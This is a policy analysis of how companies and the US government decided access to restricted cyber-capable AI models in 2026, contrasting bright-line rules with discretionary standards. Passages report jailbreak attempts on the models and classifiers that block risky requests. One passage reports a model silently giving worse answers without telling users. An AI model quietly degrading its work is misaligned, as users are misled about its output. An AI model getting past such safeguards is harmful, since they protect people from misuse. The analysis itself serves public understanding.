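# Bright-line rules or discretionary standards for access to frontier AI models

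## What rules and standards are, and which access decisions they govern

An access restriction limits who may use an AI model or what they may use it for. Companies sell most of their models to anyone with an account but hold a few back. In 2026, a leading reason for holding models back was their skill at finding flaws in software. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that its new Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that many other programs rely on. It had been there for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

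The people who maintain FFmpeg can use such a finding to repair the code, but an attacker can use it to break into systems that run FFmpeg. The search for the flaw looks much the same in both cases. Releasing the model to everyone therefore helps attackers, but withholding it from everyone leaves defenders with weaker tools. Anthropic did not plan a general release and instead gave Mythos Preview to organizations it selected. That made Mythos Preview a restricted model, one that its developer or a government withholds from general use because of dangerous capabilities.

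The people who control access to frontier AI models can write a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance exactly which models to hold back or which users to admit. A standard sets a general aim or test, such as "keep dangerous tools from people likely to misuse them", and the decision-makers work out what it requires for each model or applicant.

### Three decisions

Deciding who gets access to a frontier model involves three decisions that require different evidence. The coverage decision is whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and it depends mostly on tests of the model. The eligibility decision is whether a given person or organization may use a restricted model, and it depends on who they are, what they are responsible for, and how well they protect their passwords. The permitted-use decision is what an eligible user may do with the model. Only users' conduct after they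 get access shows whether they keep to that limit.

Anthropic made all three decisions in April 2026. It held back Mythos Preview (coverage). It admitted eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations (eligibility). It gave them the model for defensive security work (permitted use). It expected that work to include searching for flaws in their own systems and penetration testing, where a team simulates an attack to see what an intruder could exploit.

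A developer can limit what a model may be used for instead of limiting who may use it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and only vetted organizations get Mythos. Whether "the model" is restricted therefore depends on which safeguards come with it. Eligibility can also be tiered. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

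Governments can make these decisions too. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that in late June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary cleared Anthropic to restore trusted defenders' access to Mythos 5, while a government order still restricted Fable 5. A public official was therefore deciding both which of a private company's models to restrict and who could use one of them. Companies were vetting users at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organizations for its own models. Lobbying for access is most effective where the decision-maker has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among outcomes that the governing text allows.

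Each of the three decisions can take either form. The examples here are invented:

| Decision | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Restrict any model that completes 70 of 100 listed hacking tasks | Restrict any model that could give serious help to a cyberattack |
| Eligibility | Admit operators of critical infrastructure with over 1,000 staff | Admit applicants whose defensive benefit outweighs the risk of misuse |
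| Permitted use | Scan only code that the user registered beforehand | Use the model only for legitimate defensive work |

A company or an agency can use a rule for one access decision and a standard for another. For example, it could restrict models by test score and then choose users case by case.

### When the content is fixed

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Posner illustrates the difference between rules and standards with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and a requirement to drive at "reasonable" speeds. Legislators who enact the limit decide in advance how fast is too fast, and a police officer only has to read the radar. If they require reasonable speed instead, a court decides afterward whether a particular driver went too fast for the road and the weather.

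*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of legal rules, distinguishes rules from standards only by whether lawmakers give the law its content before people act or leave that to adjudicators afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The timing affects who does the work, since rules generally take more work to write than standards and less to apply.

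A *bright-line* rule must have its content fixed in advance, and it works for access decisions only if applying it depends on facts that are easy to check, such as a headcount or a test score. "Admit nobody who will misuse the model" is fixed in advance, but no official could apply it, because nobody can look up what an applicant will do next year.

Kaplow treats the distinction between rules and standards as a matter of degree. A partial list of hazardous substances, or a set of criteria, makes a standard more rule-like because it gives people some guidance ahead of time. A standard may also become more rule-like without any change in its wording. If everyone knows that the adjudicator will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, people are in almost the same position as if lawmakers had written the study's results into a rule. The same could happen with AI models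 if an agency had the power to restrict any model with "dangerous cyber capabilities" and always followed the score on one public benchmark. Developers would soon, and rightly, treat the score as the law.

This scheme needs adjusting for access decisions because most of the economic analysis concerns conduct that a court judges afterwards, such as releasing a chemical into a river. An eligibility decision comes before the applicant uses the model, so it resembles the grant of a license. Kaplow names licensing and eligibility for government benefits as settings where the analysis needs modification. Precision in the individual decision is worth more there because the outcome directly controls what happens next, and it may matter less whether people knew the details of the law beforehand. For eligibility decisions, "in advance" therefore has to mean before the person applies, and a standard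 gets its content when the decision-maker reviews the application.

Advance notice still matters, because a developer commits money to training a model long before anyone decides whether the model is covered, and might build something different if it could foresee that decision. Limits on permitted use fit the original pattern quite well, because the user acts first and somebody at the company judges afterwards whether the work was legitimate.

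A company that writes its own access rule may also be able to change it when a difficult application arrives, whereas legislators who set a speed limit cannot revise it for one driver at the roadside. If the company can do this, its rule is written in advance but does not really constrain the people who apply it.

### Complexity, vagueness and secrecy

Kaplow argues that rules can be complex and standards crude, contrary to a common assumption. Tax codes and many safety regulations consist largely of rules, and they draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax was appropriate. Standards can be crude in practice because adjudicators have limited time. Nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum. Likewise, an eligibility rule for model access could run to forty pages of sectors, certifications and exceptions, all settled before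 the first application. An official with two hundred applications to clear in a few days may apply the standard "defensive benefit outweighs the risk of misuse" by looking only at the applicant's name and size.

Standards tend to be vaguer than rules, meaning it is less certain which cases they cover, but there are exceptions. A "reasonable speed" standard clearly forbids driving past a school at 120 miles an hour. A rule can also contain a vague term. The sample rule in the table includes the precise number 1,000, but it also uses the phrase "critical infrastructure", which may or may not cover a company that makes software for power stations. Until somebody publishes a list of sectors and says which activities count, that part of the rule works as a standard.

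Discretion is different from vagueness, although the two often occur together. If a provision states that an agency *may* admit any company with over 1,000 staff, it is clear which companies are covered, but the agency can still refuse all of them. Changing "may" to *must* removes that discretion without changing how precise the provision is. A provision can also be vague and leave little discretion. If an agency must admit every operator of critical infrastructure, officials may struggle to decide whether an applicant is one, but they must admit it if they decide that it is.

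Secrecy causes the most confusion in the case of AI. Suppose the agency classifies both the tasks and the threshold in the sample coverage rule, which restricts any model that completes 70 of 100 hacking tasks. For an analyst inside the agency, this is as pure a rule as a speed limit, because applying it only requires running the tests and comparing the count with 70. The developer knows only that a threshold exists, so its engineers cannot check a model against it during training and have to wait for the agency to tell them the result. This gives the developer no more notice than a standard would. In one respect the developer is worse off, because a published standard would at least give its lawyers words to argue from. Kaplow's criterion for a rule, which is how much content both private parties and adjudicators actually have in advance, therefore gives a different answer for the agency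 than for the developer.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified benchmarking process and a threshold of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Publishing the benchmark would let developers see it, but they could contest it only if the government also allowed appeals. It is also unclear how far the threshold works as a rule inside the government. According to the interpretation in Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the order gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold.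 If the director may depart from the score, the score is only evidence, and the decision is closer to a standard.

### One applicant under two tests

The author of a rule cannot foresee every case, so applying the rule will sometimes fail to serve its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose doesn't require it to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that it should cover to serve that purpose. The 55-mile-per-hour limit forbids a careful driver to go faster on an empty road at noon, but allows someone to drive at 50 in thick fog.

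An access restriction is meant to keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. It is over-inclusive when it shuts out harmless applicants and under-inclusive when it lets dangerous ones through. Both terms refer to the people kept out, which is easy to get backwards because eligibility rules usually list the people who get in.

Suppose a team of five people applies for access to a restricted model. They maintain an open-source library, which is free, shared code that other programmers build into their products. The library unpacks compressed files, and thousands of programs contain it, including some used in hospitals and power companies. Two of the five are foreign nationals. The team wants to use the model to find flaws in the library before an attacker does. In this example all five are honest, but the people deciding on access cannot know that for certain.

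The sample rule limits access to "operators of critical infrastructure with over 1,000 staff". If there is a published list of what counts as critical infrastructure, an official can refuse the team in a minute, because it has five members and operates nothing on the list. The team could have predicted the refusal without applying. The official has no ground to consider the two foreign nationals, because the rule has no condition about nationality.

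The refusal is over-inclusive, since a flaw in this library would expose the hospitals and power companies that the rule admits. The staff minimum would also exclude many small operators, although the executive order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure operators. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it admits a utility with 4,000 employees and careless password habits, and a thief could then get in with one stolen login.

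These failures come from this particular rule, and its author could repair some of them without abandoning rules. A further clause might grant access to the maintainers of any library that at least 10,000 other software projects include. The five would then qualify on a number that anyone can check. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the form of a law from its complexity, and by that distinction some of what looks like a defect of rules is a lack of detail. A more detailed rule takes more work to write, and its author has to think of the missing case first.

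The sample standard, "applicants whose defensive benefit outweighs the risk of misuse", requires the official to gather facts about the case. To judge the benefit, the official would ask how many systems depend on the library, whether the model would find flaws that cheaper tools miss, and whether five people could repair what it finds. The team's capacity for repairs matters because models now discover flaws so quickly that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck in security work is verifying, disclosing and patching them. To judge the risk, the official would ask who holds the login, how well the team protects its computers, and whether any of the five might pass the results to someone else.

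The standard has no condition about nationality either, but officials applying it can still take nationality into account. One official may give the two foreign nationals no weight while another treats them as a reason to refuse, and both can claim to be weighing the risk of misuse. The team therefore cannot tell from the text whether it will get access.

It would have a decent case under the reasoning Anthropic gave in June 2026, when the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of them "could be catastrophic", and it planned to give priority in later expansions to maintainers of critical open-source software, among others. But every new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a team of five with no security department might not be able to.

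Under both sample tests, the team either gets the model or does not. Access could instead be limited to a narrower use. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. Through such a service, the five could receive a report on flaws in their library without anyone having to trust them with the model. They could not steer the search, and the report would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. But a bright-line rule could handle the main remaining check, which is whether these five people really maintain this library.

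## How AI companies choose who may use restricted models

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. The outside launch partners of Project Glasswing were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation, the chipmaker Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Many partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement. Anthropic described the 40-odd other organizations only as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It gave no criteria for choosing among the many companies that fit that description. It invited only open-source maintainers to apply, through a separate program. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants.

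Anthropic said more about its choices in June 2026, when it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate described organizations it had already chosen and was not a threshold for admission, so a water company with 120 million customers could not have used it to claim a place. The announcement did not include the security requirements that each new organization had to meet.

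A week later Axios reported that Anthropic was working on a formal program for deciding who would get Mythos 5 and later models, but that the program had no timeline. It opened in October.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, according to its help page. All three include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the higher tiers permit riskier security work. Until October 6, the program had a single tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet.

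Defense Access, the lowest tier, is for work such as analyzing malware or checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Both individuals and organizations can apply. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Organizations must attest that their staff use multi-factor authentication and that the organization replaces its API keys, the credentials that let software reach the model, at least every seven days. The login requirements get stricter on December 15, 2026. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. The five library maintainers from the earlier example could apply, because Anthropic names open-source maintainers among the intended users and lists no nationality or minimum size requirement.

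Red Team Access is for penetration testing and for building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need tighter security, including background checks. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. A penetration-testing firm needs one of four credentials, such as a recognized testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of the four has to meet all of these conditions:

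- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certificates
- a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the last 12 months

An outsider could check most of this evidence. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The scheme resembles a bright-line rule, except that Anthropic also states in the instructions that "Matching a row doesn't guarantee approval." A firm can therefore learn from the list what it must have, but not what else might count against it.

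Anthropic's Specialized Access tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids or the networks that carry payments between banks. Each team can have up to 25 users. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date for an answer. In October, it moved existing Glasswing members into this tier, and it did not say in its announcement that they had to meet these requirements.

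Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval covers an organization's work on its own systems. A firm that wants to use the models for its customers needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers could prompt the model themselves.

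Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and they keep any lower tier they qualified for. Anthropic promises to email a decision but not to give reasons, and it describes no appeal process. It may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that people could apply to, in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), well before Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and in August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Daybreak Red relaxes them on more of those models and adds models trained for security work.

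The gap between the tiers is wide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose high-risk requests, so these figures understate how much Blue helps with everyday defense, but Blue still gives almost no access to people whose job is to write exploits.

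Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and protect their account with a physical security key. They must also verify their identity, which includes a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red "as an exception", but nobody can apply for an exception.

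Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee approval, and neither does a commercial contract. OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Organizations get even less guidance. The two requirements for joining in OpenAI's application form for them, *Request Daybreak Access*, are completing the form accurately and being willing to answer more questions, neither of which would help a company judge its chances. A company admitted to Red needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

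Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI also forbids otherwise permitted work if the user's intent is malicious.

OpenAI gives refused applicants little recourse. It says that if verification fails and the account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants can try again, but OpenAI describes no appeal to anyone else. It also excludes some regions altogether. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologized. It told their users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

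In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check but then getting a message that either their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic's program had accepted the same researcher instantly. This is a single account, and the researcher suspected a software bug rather than a judgment about them, but could not tell from the message which it was.

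### Access for biologists

The programs for biology have vaguer conditions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organizations, which must prove their identity and show a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and public-health work. Members must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse, and OpenAI may suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund. The published terms don't mention an appeal process. Researchers who want GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology, have to apply separately. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with OpenAI. It judges them on "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety.

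Anthropic has disclosed less about its criteria. In June 2026 it planned to admit a small number of researchers from a variety of life-science organizations, but gave no conditions for entry. By August it had enrolled its first participants and was setting up the program in partnership with the US government. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invite-only, so a biologist cannot get in by meeting published criteria.

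### Screening the request instead of the person

Anthropic also restricts some uses of its models without choosing among users. It launched Claude Fable 5 for all its customers on June 9, 2026, though a government order interrupted access three days later. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to the model. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

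The classifiers do not take credentials into account. If a hospital's security chief and a thief ask Fable 5 for the same exploit, both requests go to Opus. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to vet millions of people, but a lot of harmless work is blocked. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Some users are affected far more than others. Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

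Classifiers are hard to place in Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. They operate much like rules, because developers settle how they will behave before any request arrives and no official weighs the individual case. But users cannot read the rule, so, as with a classified threshold, they learn where the line is only when they cross it. With a classifier, though, they learn this immediately and can reword the request.

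Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The blogger drkpxl wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that the model did this without telling users until researchers protested, after which Anthropic began visibly handing such requests to Opus, another of its models. A silent restriction is worse for users than an unexplained refusal, because they may assume the poor answer is the best the model can do.

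Anthropic can also restrict what comes out of the model, as it does for open-source projects with OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company opened Mythos 5 to Enterprise customers through Claude Security, a product that scans their code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasoned that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly. With that danger reduced, it could offer the scans to a whole class of paying customers without checking each one's credentials.

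### Which parts are rules and which are standards

Most of these programs combine bright-line rules with discretionary standards. In the table, "mixed" marks an element that has a fixed part and a part that needs judgment.

| Element | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing: choice of partners | Standard | Anthropic judged how much harm an attack would do, with no published cut-off |
| Glasswing: security requirements | Unknown | Anthropic did not publish them |
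| Cyber Verification Program: identity, login security, user limits | Rule | Documents, settings and headcounts settle them |
| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team evidence | Mixed | The list is fixed, but meeting it does not guarantee approval |
| Cyber Verification Program: need for Specialized Access | Standard | Reviewers assess the need in each case |
| Cyber Verification Program: forbidden uses | Mostly rule | Most entries name a specific act, such as extortion |
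| Cyber Verification Program: reapplying | Rule | Applicants wait seven days |
| Cyber Verification Program: withdrawal | Standard | Anthropic decides how to respond to a violation |
| Daybreak: age, paid plan, security key, identity | Rule | OpenAI can check each one |
| Daybreak: no Red tier for individuals | Mixed | The exclusion is clear, but OpenAI allows exceptions |
| Daybreak: risk, intended use, benefit to security | Standard | OpenAI weighs them without published weights |
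| Daybreak: forbidden uses | Mixed | Resale is easy to define; malicious intent is not |
| OpenAI biology: identity and affiliation | Rule | Documents settle them |
| OpenAI biology: research purpose, safety indicators | Standard | OpenAI judges the institution and its plans |
| Anthropic biology: invitation | Unknown | Anthropic gave no test for entry |
| Fable 5: classifiers | Rule in operation | Software applies a line that users cannot read |
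| Claude Security: finished results only | Rule | No customer can prompt the model |

The rules mostly cover who the applicants are and how well they secure their accounts. Both companies use their own judgment on the harder question of whether a particular applicant should have the model.

### Criticism of private selection

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, objected to this arrangement in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* in June 2026. RUSI accepted that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them different levels of access, but it objected to AI companies setting their standards ad hoc. It asked who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those left out. RUSI also thought the lack of a shared standard was bad for the companies, because each has to negotiate alone when a government pressures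 it.

This criticism fits Project Glasswing well. Anthropic gave about 200 organizations a powerful tool, and a company it passed over had no criteria to cite and no one else to appeal to. The criticism fits the October program less well because Anthropic now publishes lists of evidence. RUSI's point about recourse still applies to both companies, since reapplying just sends the request back to the same company.

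Two months before RUSI wrote, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and said it would automate the process over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The age limit and the security key are clear and objective criteria, but the applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is not, and a large security vendor could demonstrate it much more easily than a researcher working alone. OpenAI does have a reason to keep some discretion, because an identity check reveals very little about what an applicant intends.

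When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be the ideal home for such projects. It did not say whether that body would choose who gets the models. If the body did, it would also have to decide whose infrastructure counts as critical, and an American software company and a European government might in good faith draw up quite different lists.

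## How the US government took part in access decisions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made access decisions largely by themselves until June 2026. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The Commerce Department also issued a legally binding directive that barred foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models, and the White House made a nonbinding request that OpenAI keep a new model from most of its customers. Officials took both actions before the voluntary review was ready.

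### Executive Order 14409

Political infighting over how strict the review should be and whether to make it mandatory had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump signed it on June 2. Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian government networks, 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

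The benchmark determines which models are covered. The text in the Federal Register clearly lets the NSA director, after consulting other officials, set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The text is less clear about whether the director also decides if a particular model has crossed that threshold, as Koopman and others assume. Developers cannot opt out of this part. Breaking Defense pointed out that the NSA can assess a model without its developer's cooperation and may or may not tell the developer the result, so a company might not know that its model is covered. The label alone does not oblige the company to do anything.

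The framework is the voluntary part. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If the model would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

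The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security noted that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access lasts and no terms for anyone else's access. The order therefore doesn't limit how long ordinary customers could wait.

The order also leaves "trusted partner" undefined. It gives only the purpose of choosing these partners, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Officials could use that purpose as a standard, but it is so loose that almost any bank, hospital or software company could claim to qualify. None of them could sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

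The administration has since relied on section 3(c) more than any other clause. Under it, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a license, but the clause does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

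### The June 12 directive

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied both controls to the models. In a letter that Bloomberg obtained, he told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the Bloomberg story as carried by News Times.

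Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied immediately and covered the company's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

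The ban itself was a bright-line rule. Access depended on users' location and nationality, and Anthropic could not consider what they wanted the model for. Of the five library maintainers in the earlier example, the three Americans could have kept using Fable 5 at home under the rule. Their two foreign colleagues would have been shut out unless Commerce granted a license, however well they had maintained the library. But nationality is easy to check for one applicant with a passport and hard to check for hundreds of millions of users in one evening, so in practice all five would have lost access.

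Lutnick's decision to impose the rule was discretionary. The government had published no test by which Anthropic could have predicted that these two models would trigger a ban, or that the ban would depend on nationality. Once the directive was issued, however, users could easily predict how it would apply to them.

### The reasons for the ban

An administration official gave reasons for blocking foreign access in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. Officials then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

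The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

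How good Anthropic's answer is depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible tests. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based test, they restrict a model because it has a dangerous capability, regardless of what other tools are available. Anthropic's evidence matters a great deal under the incremental-risk test but hardly at all under the capability-based one.

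There is a serious argument for each test. If weaker models can already do the same thing, a ban does a lot of harm to American companies and their allies and denies an adversary very little. But nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of new danger may act too late. Hoefer adds that the capability-based test is much easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, and that this inclines agencies toward the broader restriction. In his letter, Lutnick did not commit the government to either test.

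Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) points to a further possible motive. It describes earlier US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that concern drove the decision, the government was worried about who was eligible for access, and Anthropic's evidence about weaker models was irrelevant. Hoefer argues that enforcement decisions can build up until they work like a rule. That would be harder here, because a developer who does not know why the government restricted Fable 5 cannot tell which future models resemble it.

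### The partial release and the reversal

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners", named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor, the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, so access depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

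A list of names is easier to apply than a nationality rule, since Anthropic only had to look up the customer. But there were no criteria an organization could meet to be added to the list. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited as the reason an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a technology will reach people who should not have it. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of conditions. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier restricted every user, not only the foreigners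 covered by the original ban, and it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The table compares the government's restrictions with the access people actually had.

| Dates in 2026 | What the government required | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | No license | Fable 5: all customers. Mythos 5: partners chosen by Anthropic |
| June 12–26 | A license for foreign nationals and for use abroad | Nobody |
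| June 26–30 | The same, except for Mythos 5 at the listed institutions | Fable 5: nobody. Mythos 5: listed institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | No license | Fable 5: all customers. Mythos 5: a set of US organizations at first |

For two weeks, the ban was far more over-inclusive in practice than on paper. It also cut off friendly governments. Chatham House reported that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later. After the license requirement ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the US government on which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

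The legal basis for the directive remains unsettled. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) explains that export law assumes something moves from one country to another. When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays on its server and only its answers are sent to Paris. Treating that as an export may be defensible, but the government withdrew the controls and left the question open.

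### GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was a request, not a directive, and it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

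Axios' source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This standard covers models based on their similarity to Mythos. It gives developers a little guidance, since they know roughly what Mythos can do, but officials decide how similar a model has to be.

OpenAI, however, reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because no benchmark threshold can capture every way people might use a model.

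The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not customer-by-customer approval. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), citing OpenAI, also reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they got the model. If so, officials were deciding who was eligible without having published any criteria.

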